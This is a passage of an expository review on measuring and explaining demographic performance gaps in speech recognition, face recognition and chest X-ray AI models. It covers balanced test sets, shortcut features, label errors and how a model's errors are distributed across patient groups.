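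Repeated clips from the same person are a more serious problem for the published precision. Koenecke and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.004, which are plausible for thousands of independent clips but not for clips from 115 people. If the standard deviation between speakers is 0.15, which Herron and colleagues consider reasonable, the gap of 0.16 has a margin of error of about 0.06 and is still far too large to be due to chance.

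Koenecke and colleagues also checked whether the gap arose because the two groups had said different things. They found 206 short phrases that Black and White speakers of the same gender and similar age had said word for word. The average error rate on these phrases was about 0.19 for Black speakers and 0.10 for White speakers. Both rates were lower than on the full clips, but the rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high. The gap on these phrases must therefore come from the sound of the recordings, which includes pronunciation and rhythm but also the microphone and background noise.

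The matching left two differences uncontrolled. All the White speakers came from California and all the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so region could account for some of the gap. In addition, the interviews from Princeville, North Carolina, were on cassette tapes from 2004, while those from the other sites were digital. The median error rates by location were:

| | Speakers | Median word error rate | Dialect density |
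|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | Black | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | Black | 0.31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | Black | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Sacramento, California | White | 0.18 | |
| Humboldt County, California | White | 0.15 | |

A linguist measured dialect density, the number of features of African American Vernacular English per word, in 50 clips from each of the three eastern sites. Error rates rose with dialect density, and in Rochester, where density was lowest, they were close to those for White Californians. But only 13 of the speakers came from Rochester, so they may not be typical of Black speakers there. The tapes can't explain the high error rate in Washington, where the recordings were digital.

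Koenecke and colleagues called for comparisons within one region. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites a study of four ethnic dialects from the Pacific Northwest, in which Wassink and colleagues also found more errors for speakers of African American English. Region is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Where speech audits stand in 2026

The five systems from 2020 are out of date, but researchers continue to report gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) describes the differences between standard and minority varieties of English as enduring. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites a study of home health care in which an Amazon system had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients.

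Newer test sets fix in advance what people say. Fair-Speech, which *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) uses as a benchmark, has about 26,470 recordings of US speakers reading the same prompted sentences. Differences in vocabulary therefore can't produce a gap, but the set would also miss a system that handles a dialect's vocabulary or grammar badly.

Holding the text constant doesn't balance the mix of speakers either. Herron and colleagues point out that Fair-Speech's creators reported twice the error rate for men as for women, although the men in the set were far more likely to be African American. The creators did not compare men and women within racial groups, so race may explain part of the difference. In the wider literature, Herron and colleagues found some studies with significantly worse results for women than for men and others with significantly better results for women. They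 attribute these contradictions mostly to differences in method.

They recommend calculating each speaker's error rate and then averaging over speakers, so that a talkative person doesn't dominate the group's result. They estimate that detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes about 35 speakers per group. Adding more recordings of the same people helps only a little, as does adding more scans of the same patient.

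They also suggest a test for hidden imbalance. Human voices change little during middle age, so a system should perform about equally well on, say, speakers in their late thirties and late forties. A clear gap between two such groups suggests they differ in some other way.

### Hairstyles and face recognition

A face matcher gives two photographs a similarity score. It makes a false match when photographs of two different people score above a set threshold, and a false non-match when two photographs of the same person score below it. Researchers have reported lower accuracy for women since at least 2002, with many studies finding more errors of both kinds.

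An early explanation for the gender gap in face recognition was how much of the face is visible. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020) found that hair covers more of women's faces on average, and that women's faces differ less from one another than men's do. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) extended the work to makeup, Asian faces and a commercial matcher. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues wrote in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) that this earlier work explained women's extra false non-matches but not their extra false matches.

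Bhatta and colleagues suspected that beards contributed to the accuracy gap between men and women. Face-matching software can tell two men apart more easily if only one has a beard. In MORPH, a large collection of police-style photographs, their software detected facial hair in 90% of African American men's images and 70% of White men's, but in almost none of the women's.

They balanced the sexes in three steps:

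1. They removed all images of bald people.
2. They removed all images with facial hair.
3. For each remaining image of a woman, they found the image of a man whose hair covered the most similar area, and kept the pair if the overlap was at least 80%.

They measured the gap with d-prime, the distance between women's and men's average similarity scores in units of the scores' standard deviation. The table gives results for ArcFace, a widely used face matcher, including, as a check, results on 1,000 random subsets of the same size.

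| | All images | Balanced images | Random subsets, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people, African American | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.50 (0.02) |
| Different people, White | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.24 (0.03) |
| Same person, African American | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.31 (0.15) |
| Same person, White | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.40 (0.25) |

For pairs of images of different people, balancing removed 75% of the gap among African Americans and 24% among White people. A second matcher, trained on equal numbers of women and men, had gaps of similar size before balancing, and balancing removed 79% and 61% of them, respectively. Changing the test images therefore removed much of a gap that training on equal numbers had not eliminated.

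The results for photographs of the same person look even better but are less certain. The balanced values are only 1.6 and 2.1 standard deviations below the random average, because so few people in the balanced sets have more than one photograph. Bhatta and colleagues regard a balanced value more than one standard deviation from the average as very unlikely to be chance, but about one random subset in six would normally fall that far below it. The result for photographs of different African American people is much stronger, at about 20 standard deviations.

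The balanced sets are also a narrow selection, with only 4% of the images of African American men (2,127 of 56,245) and 2% of those of White men (684 of 35,276). The facial-hair software recognised only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African American faces as clean-shaven, compared with 81 of 100 for White men, so it probably excluded many suitable images. The researchers did not balance makeup, and the photographs had controlled lighting and poses, so the gap may have other causes in everyday pictures. Both matchers are several years old, and the result may not apply to current ones.

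### Why matching gave different results

For faces, the result depended heavily on which characteristics were balanced. Bhatta and colleagues describe an earlier study that balanced pose, expression, makeup and hair over the forehead in the same MORPH collection, separately and together, but accuracy still differed between groups. An evaluator who tested only those characteristics might have attributed the gap to the matcher. Similarly, Daneshjou and colleagues had matched the skin-lesion groups on age, sex and whether the lesion was malignant, but the gap shrank after a further adjustment for the rarity of the cancer.

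In speech, researchers have tested other obvious explanations for the gap more thoroughly. The gap remained when speakers used identical words, and another team found one among speakers from a single region. Errors correlate most closely with dialect, and judging by the Rochester results, matching speakers on dialect would probably shrink the gap. But a comparison that included only Black speakers who use few dialect features would leave out the people for whom the systems work worst.

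Hairstyles raise the same difficulty. ArcFace's performance differs much less between the sexes when the men are clean-shaven and the men's and women's hair covers a similar area. But most of the men in MORPH have beards, and ArcFace produces fewer false matches between them than between women. A police force that used it on similar photographs would still get more false matches for women.

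## Finding the cause of a gap that remains

Suppose an evaluator has balanced the groups on age and disease, and a gap remains that is too large to be due to chance. It may come from the decision threshold, from a feature that nobody held constant, from the model's use of group membership, or from a shortage of training images. Label errors can also leave a gap, and the checks below can't rule them out. It makes sense to start with the cheapest check:

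1. Compare the groups' ROC curves, which requires only the saved scores.
2. Look for features that differ between the groups, which often means annotating images by hand.
3. Test whether the model uses group membership, which requires access to its internal features and usually some retraining.
4. Retrain the model with different shares of each group.

### Reading the ROC curves

The invented figures below describe one model tested on three groups with the same ages and prevalence. The last column shows the TPR when each group has its own threshold, set to give an FPR of 0.20.

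| | TPR, shared threshold | FPR, shared threshold | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Group B | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Group C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

At the shared threshold, the model misses about 30% of ill patients in both Group B and Group C, but for different reasons. Group B has the same ROC curve as Group A, but the model gives all its patients slightly lower scores, so fewer of its ill patients reach the threshold. Group C's ROC curve is lower than Group A's along its whole length.

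A hospital can correct Group B's error rates without retraining the model by lowering the group's threshold or recalibrating its scores, but the earlier objections to separate thresholds for racial groups still apply. When a recorded property of the image causes the shift, the hospital can set thresholds by that property instead. Lotter, cited by Lotfinia and colleagues, reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view.

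Calibration helps to show whether the shift is a mistake. The evaluator should check it on the original test set, because resampling to a new prevalence changes the share of ill patients at every score. If 30% of Group A's patients with a score of 0.3 are ill, but 42% of Group B's are, the scores understate Group B's risk and need recalibrating. If the scores are accurate for both groups, a lower threshold for Group B would equalise the error rates, but the hospital would then treat patients with the same estimated risk differently. Equal error rates and equal calibration can also conflict in practice. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that "no finding" models with smaller FPR gaps between age groups had larger gaps in calibration error, with a correlation of −0.85.

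In Group C, lowering the threshold enough to find 80% of the ill patients would raise the FPR to 0.30, so this group needs a better model or more informative images.

Two ROC curves can cross and still have the same AUC, so the evaluator should also compare the groups' TPRs at the same FPR, close to the threshold that the hospital will use.

The racial gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues measured mostly resemble Group B's. In the Boston data, the racial group with the lowest FPR also had the lowest TPR in 60 of the 117 models, whereas we would expect about 29 if the two rankings were unrelated. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold before retraining, though they did not test any method of adjusting it.

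Their data are much less informative about gaps like Group C's. They found no significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital, but in Boston the difference typically had to exceed 0.08 to count as significant, even before they corrected for multiple tests. They also added random noise to one group's scores to check their test's sensitivity. When the noise produced a typical AUC difference of 0.04, close to Group C's deficit of 0.05, the test detected it only 25% of the time.

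### Chest drains and ECG wires

A feature that was not held constant adds to a gap in the same way as age does. Among patients with the same label, its contribution is the difference in how common the feature is between the two groups, multiplied by the difference in error rates between patients with and without it. For example, a model might find 90% of cases with the feature and 60% of cases without it. If the feature is 7 percentage points more common among one group's cases, it accounts for about two percentage points of the TPR gap.

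For example, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, found that models detected pneumothorax better in men than in women in ChestX-ray14, whatever the share of women in the training data. In CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital, models detected it better in women, so anatomy alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) looked for the cause by clustering images according to the model's internal features, separately for images with and without the pneumothorax label. It then ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's score and the label (1 or 0). The best and worst clusters contained different shares of images with a chest drain. A drain is the standard treatment for pneumothorax, so a patient who has one has probably already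 been diagnosed. The model gave higher scores to images with a drain in both datasets and both sexes, with or without the pneumothorax label.

The share of images with a drain also differed by sex:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures fit the reversal. In ChestX-ray14, men with pneumothorax have drains more often than women with it, which makes the men's cases easier to detect. In CheXpert, men without pneumothorax have drains more often than women without it, which leads to false alarms. A model that used only drains to detect pneumothorax would have an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women in CheXpert.

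Olesen and colleagues then equalized the prevalence of drains between men and women in the CheXpert test data. The AUC gap went from significant (p < 0.001) to not significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drains cause a large part of the gap. The evidence is good but not complete, because only 972 CheXpert images had drain annotations, and a gap can lose significance without disappearing. Some of the annotators were not experts, and the clusters also differed in other illnesses.

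Adding women's X-rays to the training data would not by itself stop the model from treating a drain as a sign of pneumothorax. Balancing drains in the test set wouldn't either, so the model would still tend to miss pneumothorax in patients without a drain, including undiagnosed patients.

For atelectasis, Olesen and colleagues noticed that the best and worst clusters seemed to differ in how often images showed ECG wires, the cables of a heart monitor. They checked 100 images from each cluster. In the best cluster, wires appeared in 99% of images with atelectasis and 10% of images without it. In the worst cluster, they appeared in 50% of images with atelectasis and 95% of images without it. The model therefore seems to associate wires with atelectasis. This explanation for the sex gap is still a hypothesis, because the researchers did not report how often wires appeared in men and women or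 repeat the test with wires balanced.

### Searching for subgroups automatically

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* describes a similar search in 223,228 CheXpert images, this time on the task of detecting an enlarged heart. The researchers clustered the images into 15 subgroups using features from CLIP, a general image-and-text model, and the scores of the model under test. They compared these subgroups with 17 recorded groups defined by sex, age, race, body mass index, X-ray view and other conditions.

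| | Range over recorded groups | Range over discovered subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 |
| TPR | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |
| AUC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |

The discovered subgroups had much larger gaps, partly because the clustering used the model's own scores and could therefore gather high-scoring images into one subgroup. The subgroup with a TPR of 0.98 had a specificity of only 0.02, which means that the model flagged nearly every image in it. It was also the only one of the 15 subgroups whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining images. Prevalence ranged from 8% to 61% across the subgroups, which affects accuracy.

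The method is more useful for suggesting features to examine. One subgroup with low accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers. After the researchers retrained the model to do better on that subgroup, the model's balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. At most 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the improvement could be due to chance. Other subgroups had no clear connection to any recorded characteristic, so a radiologist would have to look at the images to find what they had in common.

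An evaluator investigating a racial gap would next count how often each racial group's images fall into each subgroup. A subgroup with a high error rate contributes to the gap only if one racial group is overrepresented in it.

### Retraining the last layer

A model might also respond to race itself. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can identify patients' recorded race from chest X-rays. Body mass index does not explain this ability. On its own, it predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while image models reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with a similar index.

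Gichoya and colleagues tested whether disease models also contain this information by retraining the last layer. Most of a neural network turns an image into a list of features, and the last layer combines those features into a disease score. The researchers kept the features fixed and replaced the last layer with a new one trained to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, the features contain information about race.

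But the original last layer may not use that information. Suppose a network has two features, x and y, and its disease score is x + y. If x − y differs between racial groups, a new last layer can predict race from it, even if the disease score has the same distribution in every group.

Glocker and colleagues ran the test on CheXpert with features from four networks. Each cell gives the AUC for distinguishing one racial group from the others.

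| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained only on White patients | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had no X-rays in its training data, so it can't have learned to use race as a shortcut for disease. But its features predicted race as well as the disease model's did. Being able to predict race from a model's features is therefore weak evidence that the model uses race to predict disease. A clear failure to predict race would be more informative, because a model can't use information that its features don't contain.

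### Multitask training and plots of the features

Glocker and colleagues also trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUCs for disease were almost the same as the ordinary model's, which they took as a sign that race and sex may not help to detect disease. They acknowledge that the ordinary model may instead already recognise race, so that teaching it to do so adds nothing. But the multitask network's AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than that of the last-layer test on the ordinary model, so the ordinary model encodes race less strongly than it could.

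The two models differed more in their error rates than in their AUCs. For pleural effusion in the Boston data, the TPR gap between White and Black patients grew from 5 points with the ordinary model to 12 with the multitask model, while the AUC was 0.89 for White patients and 0.91 for Black patients with both models. For "no finding", the FPR gap grew from 6 points to 9. Because there was only one model of each kind, some of the increase could be random variation between training runs. But we would expect this pattern if the multitask model's stronger encoding of race lowered Black patients' effusion scores as a group, and comparing AUCs would not reveal that shift.

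Glocker and colleagues also plotted the features. Because the network has 1,024 of them, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the features vary most. If the racial groups separated along the same direction as ill and healthy patients, the model might be using race to predict disease. The researchers saw no obvious pattern for race or sex in the ordinary model. In the multitask model, patients clearly separated by race and sex, but mostly along different directions from disease.

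The plots show only four directions, and a small shift is hard to see in them. Statistical tests on the same patients did find a difference in the ordinary model's effusion scores between Black and White patients (p = 0.00025). The researchers had balanced these patients for age and prevalence, but a difference in severity could also shift the scores. A shift found by the plots or tests therefore doesn't show that race caused it.

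### Changing how strongly the model encodes age or race

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, went further by changing how strongly models encoded age and measuring the effect on the gap. They added a second output that predicted age from the same features as the disease output. One setting controlled whether training made the features reveal more or less about age. They trained five models at each of 25 values of this setting, for a total of 125 models per experiment. They then checked whether models that encoded age more strongly also had error rates that varied more with age.

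The table gives the rank correlations, with the sign chosen so that a positive value means stronger encoding goes with larger gaps.

| Condition and training data | Characteristic | Correlation | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 0.22 | Yes |
| Effusion, ill patients made 11 years older on average | Age | 0.67 | Yes |
| Effusion, ages balanced | Age | −0.12 | No |
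| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | No |

The test detected the shortcut that Brown and colleagues had deliberately strengthened, and detected none after they balanced the ages in the training data. The results also showed again that how well a model encodes age is, alone, a poor guide to whether it uses age as a shortcut. Among effusion models that encoded age about equally well, the odds of a positive result changed by an average of 47% per decade of life after training on the biased data, but by 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

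In the acne experiment, the model encoded age strongly and found far fewer cases in older patients, but changing the encoding made no consistent difference. The gap may have another cause, such as how acne looks at different ages or the quality of the labels. However, with p = 0.07, the result doesn't rule out a weak shortcut. The test doesn't measure how much of a gap the shortcut causes, and it is unreliable if the encoding barely changes or the subgroups are small.

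Yang and colleagues found a similar relationship across a much larger set of models, including 3,456 trained on the Boston data. Models that encoded demographics more strongly had larger gaps in missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. They did not balance the test set, but they tested every model for a given condition on the same images, so the mix of patients can't by itself explain these correlations.

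Such a correlation doesn't prove that the encoding causes the gap, since a training setting could affect both. Yang and colleagues also tried training methods that remove demographic information, some of which closed gaps with little loss of AUC. The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of condition and characteristic, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston.

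### Encoding without apparent use

A June 2026 study by Kim, Kim and colleagues, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, seems to point the other way. The researchers took fixed features from six foundation models and removed the part that a linear formula could predict from a given patient characteristic. They then trained a new disease classifier on what was left and measured how far its AUC fell, averaged over ten labels.

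| | AUC for predicting the characteristic | Fall in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The features revealed sex and race more clearly than heart failure, but the disease classifiers depended much more on heart failure. Removing race also barely changed the average AUC gap between the best- and worst-scoring of four racial groups, which fell from 0.071 to 0.070. Part of that gap is probably due to chance, because some of the groups were small. Averaged over models and labels, the four groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

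Race could still affect error rates despite these results. If a model lowered every Black patient's score by the same amount, removing race from the features could undo this shift without changing the AUC in any group. Kim and colleagues report much larger gaps at a fixed threshold, including FPR gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 by age and race, but their main removal results concern AUC. Their method also removes only linear information. A small neural network could still identify sex and race from the remaining features, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91.

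Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used a similar linear method to remove sex, race and age together from foundation-model features. They measured the FPR for "no finding" at a fixed threshold, and the gaps between age groups shrank. The choice of measure may therefore explain part of the disagreement between studies, though they also removed different information and used a different dataset. To test whether a model's use of race causes a gap like the one for pleural effusion, an evaluator should compare TPRs and FPRs on a balanced test set before and after removing the race information.

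### Testing for too little training data

Researchers often blame a gap on a group's small share of the training data. Rafferty and Rajan found an AUC of 0.85 for men and 0.80 for women in CheXpert and linked the difference to the larger share of men (66%). They also linked low F1 scores in patients under 40 to that group's small share. But F1 falls as prevalence falls, and young patients are less often ill, so a low score in a small group doesn't show that more training images would raise the score.

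A direct test of whether scarcity in the training data causes the gap is to train the model several times, varying the group's share of the images but keeping the total number the same. If the total also grew, performance might improve because the model had more data. If scarcity is the cause, the group's results should improve as its share rises.

Weng and colleagues did this for men and women. In most cases, the sex that supplied more of the training images did not have the better results, as it should have if imbalance were the only cause of the gaps. Representation can still matter. Olesen and colleagues cite earlier work by Larrazabal and colleagues in which models performed better for a sex when it supplied more of the training data, although some gaps remained with equal numbers.

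In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues extended the test to many characteristics. They trained a model on a random sample, then trained it further on each of 11 datasets of equal size, with a group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. For pleural effusion in the Boston data, accuracy on older patients was the same whether the further training included only older patients or none. But in a collection of skin images, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the further training included none of them.

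A group's small share of the original training data did not reliably predict whether it would benefit from more images, and neither did poor initial performance. A better predictor was how far apart the two groups were in the model's features, among people with the same label. Alloula and colleagues measured this by the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the distance is at most ε for each label, and two versions of the last layer differ only in the mix of groups they were trained on, then

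change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If the distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 0.01, the group's accuracy can change by at most 0.05. An evaluator can therefore estimate the distance first and retrain only for groups that are far apart. The estimate tends to be too high for small groups, so collecting more images could seem worthwhile when it isn't.

When Alloula and colleagues adapted two chest X-ray foundation models, balancing the training data by sex or race had little effect on accuracy, while balancing it by X-ray view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by about three percentage points. The original models had already been trained on a broad mix of patients, including groups that were missing from the further training. When the researchers trained models from scratch, a group's share of the training data had an effect up to ten times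 as large.

Accuracy can also hide a shift in scores, because a group's TPR and specificity can move in opposite directions. Lotfinia and colleagues instead measured FPR and found a median racial gap within hospitals of 0.089 for models whose encoders were trained on the natural mix of patients, and 0.096 for models whose encoders were trained on racially balanced data. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity, because the balanced training set was much smaller and the final classifiers still learned from the natural mix. A better test would keep the total size of the training set fixed, vary the group's share in every stage of training, and compare both the ROC curves and the error rates at the shared threshold.

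## What a balanced test set cannot show

Balancing lets an evaluator compare groups that have the same mix of age and disease, but the comparison still depends on accurate labels. It doesn't show whether another model could have served a group better, or how many patients in each group a hospital would fail to treat. If the groups differ in age or disease because of unequal care, balancing removes the effects of that inequality from the results.

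### Wrong labels

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 patients in Group B are healthy and 500 are ill, but the radiology reports mention the illness for only 300 of the ill patients. The other 200 have the label "no finding" in the test set, as do the 500 healthy patients. The table compares a model that is right about every patient with a model that reproduces every label.

| | Right about everyone | Copies the records |
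|---|---|---|
| TPR for "no finding", against the records | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| FPR for "no finding", against the records | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of the 500 ill patients classified as healthy | 0.00 | 0.40 |

If Group A's labels are correct, the accurate model has a TPR of 1.00 in Group A and 0.71 in Group B, so it appears to overdiagnose Group B. The copying model shows no gap, although it classifies 200 ill people as healthy. The FPR, which researchers use to measure underdiagnosis, is the same for both models because it is calculated only from patients whose illness is recorded.

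Balancing doesn't help, because the evaluator still draws from the 700 patients with the "no finding" label, and on average two in seven of those drawn will be ill. If doctors overlook illness more often in the young, changing the target age mix will shift the accurate model's TPR without correcting it. Suppose 350 of the 700 patients are young, and doctors overlooked illness in 150 of them and in 50 of the others. The accurate model's TPR would be 0.80 with a target of 20% young patients and 0.63 with a target of 80%. The copying model would score 1.00 with either target.

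Bernhardt and colleagues see a contradiction in using randomly split data to study this problem, as the 2021 underdiagnosis study did. To interpret a gap as underdiagnosis by the model, researchers have to assume that the test labels are largely correct in every group. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be largely correct too, and the model could not have learned to underdiagnose from them. This argument is sound for bias that comes from labels, but it doesn't apply to other causes, such as too few training images from a group.

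Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accept that their labels may contain doctors' underdiagnosis, and argue that a model can add to it. The FPR covers only patients whom the reports describe as ill, so the misses it counts are in addition to the doctors' misses. If the copying model also missed 45 of the 300 recorded cases, its measured FPR would be 0.15, but it would classify 245 of the 500 ill patients (49%) as healthy.

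Labels can distort the comparison even if they are equally accurate for both groups. Suppose the reports miss 10% of ill patients in both groups, and that 400 of 1,000 patients are ill in Group A and 600 of 1,000 in Group B. The "no finding" label then covers 600 healthy and 40 ill patients in Group A, and 400 healthy and 60 ill patients in Group B. Measured against these labels, a model that classifies every patient correctly has a TPR of 0.94 in Group A and 0.87 in Group B. Balancing on the recorded label doesn't remove this gap, because it doesn't change the share of ill patients among those with the label.

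If that share is e, and the model handles overlooked patients like other ill patients, then

measured TPR = (1 − e) × true TPR + e × true FPR

This could matter in the Boston data, where 38% of Black patients' scans and 29% of White patients' scans have the "no finding" label. If the reports miss 5% of abnormal scans in both groups, e is about 9% for Black patients and 13% for White patients. A model with a true TPR of 0.80 and a true FPR of 0.20 in both groups would have a measured TPR 2.6 points higher for Black patients, which is close to the three-point gap that remained after balancing. The real effect is probably smaller, because abnormal scans that radiologists miss are likely to also look healthier to the model.

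### Relabelling and confirmed outcomes

People who reread the reports can correct only the software's mistakes, though these can be substantial. Bernhardt and colleagues cite an F1 score of 0.76 for CheXpert's "no finding" label when compared with radiologists' annotations. Radiologists who reread the images can also correct what the original report missed. Rafferty and Rajan note that most labelling software assigns labels to a whole report or examination, so a label may not match what a particular image shows. Rereading the images solves this problem too.

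Rafferty and Rajan consider relabelling whole collections by hand impractical. Collections labelled entirely by experts, such as JSRT, often have fewer than 1,000 images, but detecting a three-point gap in FPR takes about 2,900 scans per group. As a compromise, they recommend having experts check a representative subset. They also prefer to label uncertain findings as uncertain rather than force them into "present" or "absent".

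The subset has to include images on which the model's output matches the records. The copying model's output always matches them, so checking only the mismatches would miss all of its errors. A random sample of 50 of its 700 "no finding" patients would contain about 14 who are ill. The estimated label error would then be 28%, plus or minus 12 points, which is enough to show that the perfect TPR is false. The evaluator needs such a sample from every group, because the error may differ between groups. The radiologists should not see the original report, the patient's race or the model's output.

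Radiologists who reread an image may miss the same faint signs their colleagues missed. Confirmed outcomes, such as a biopsy or a cancer diagnosis within two years, avoid this problem but exist only for patients doctors tested or followed up. Suppose each group has 100 ill patients, 60 with obvious disease and 40 with subtle disease, and the model finds 95% of the obvious cases and 50% of the subtle ones. Its true TPR is 0.77 in both groups. If doctors confirm all the obvious cases in both groups, but only half of the subtle cases in Group A and a tenth in Group B, the TPR among confirmed cases is 0.84 in Group A and 0.92 in Group B. The model therefore appears to work better for the group that gets fewer tests, as in the earlier example of biopsied moles. Testing a random sample of patients, whatever their symptoms, would remove this distortion, but it is expensive and hard to justify if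 the test is invasive.

### Models that serve every group badly

A model that gives every patient a random score has the same TPR and FPR in every group, apart from chance variation, so it would pass any balanced comparison. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their controlled comparisons may mislead when a model fits the data poorly. These comparisons can't separate errors caused by poor fit, for instance because a group was underrepresented in training, from errors that even the best possible model would make.

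In the earlier example about age, the model classified 30% of young patients and 15% of old patients with an abnormality as healthy. These rates were the same in both demographic groups, and the gap between the groups disappeared once their ages matched. Suppose the developer had trained the model mostly on old patients, and that a model trained on enough young patients would classify only 16% of young patients with an abnormality as healthy.

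| | FPR of the existing model | FPR of the better model | Avoidable misses per 1,000 ill patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (20% young) | 0.180 | 0.152 | 28 |
| Group B (60% young) | 0.240 | 0.156 | 84 |

The developer's choice of training data harms Group B three times as much as Group A, yet the balanced comparison shows no gap.

Comparing patients with the same score can also fail. Suppose 20% of each group is ill. In Group A, the model gives half the patients a score of 0.05, and 5% of them are ill. It gives the other half a score of 0.35, and 35% of them are ill. In Group B, it gives everyone a score of 0.20. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but with a threshold of 0.25, the model finds 88% of the ill patients in Group A and none in Group B.

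An evaluator can guard against this by comparing each group's error rates with an outside standard, such as radiologists reading the same images, a competing model, or a model trained only on that group. For example, when Pfohl and colleagues used census data to train a single model to predict income for all racial and ethnic groups, its scores were miscalibrated for people in the "Other" category. Adding race and ethnicity as inputs did not correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. The researchers suggest the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because the data contained relatively few of its members.

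If a separate model does better, the shared model had room to improve. If it does no better, the evaluator learns little, because a small group provides far fewer training examples.

### Who bears the errors

A balanced test set can help show whether a model treats similar patients alike, but not who is affected by its errors. The published results for Boston illustrate the difference. The table combines the error rates on the original test set with the share of each group's scans that carry each label. The counts are approximate because those shares come from the whole Boston sample rather than the test set.

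| Per 1,000 scans | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans | 710 | 620 |
| Abnormal scans classified as "no finding" | 135 | 155 |
| Scans with pleural effusion | 270 | 160 |
| Effusions missed | 43 | 34 |

On the balanced test set, the false positive rates for "no finding" were 0.20 for White patients and 0.21 for Black patients, so the model missed abnormal scans at nearly the same rate in Black and White patients of similar age. A hospital that relied on the model would still miss about 20 more abnormal scans per 1,000 among its Black patients than among its White patients.

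For pleural effusion, which group fares worse depends on whether missed cases are counted per ill patient or per 1,000 scans. The model misses 21% of effusions in Black patients and 16% in White patients. But White patients have more effusions, so the model misses more of them per 1,000 scans. The rate per ill patient is usually the fairer comparison because it measures the risk to someone who needs treatment. The number per 1,000 scans is more useful for planning, such as when a hospital decides how many scans a second doctor should check.

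Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue for putting consequences first. A patient whom a triage system wrongly classifies as healthy gets a lower priority and may go untreated. They consider this potentially worse than a misdiagnosis, because a misdiagnosed patient still sees a doctor, who may notice the mistake. The errors may also fall on people whom doctors already overlook. The paper cites evidence that doctors miss chronic obstructive pulmonary disease more often in Black patients than in non-Hispanic White patients. These harms are no smaller when the overlooked patients are young.

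There is also a good case for asking whether the model treats similar patients alike. Equalizing overall error rates can require a hospital to treat similar patients differently. In the age example, the FPR was 0.18 in Group A and 0.24 in Group B. A separate threshold for Group B could lower its rate to 0.18, for example by reducing it from 0.30 to about 0.23 among the young and from 0.15 to about 0.11 among the old. The model would then miss 30% of young patients in Group A and about 23% of equally ill young patients in Group B. Improving the model for young patients would help both groups and avoid this conflict, but the evaluator would not know to try this without comparing patients of the same age.

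Pfohl and colleagues mostly ask whether a model predicts well for every group, but they consider this a fair goal only under certain conditions. It can be fair if patients at higher risk benefit more from treatment and the hospital has room for everyone who needs it. When places are scarce, moving one patient up the queue moves another down, and even accurate scores don't settle who should go first. They judge fairness by what happens to patients when a hospital acts on the scores, so no test of the model alone can establish it.

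A balanced test set can make a model appear equal across groups in a way that is impossible in practice. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that an imperfect model cannot have equal TPR, FPR and PPV in two groups with different prevalence. On a balanced set, all three can be equal because prevalence is equal. With the same TPR and FPR, PPV would differ between the groups in the hospital, where prevalence differs.

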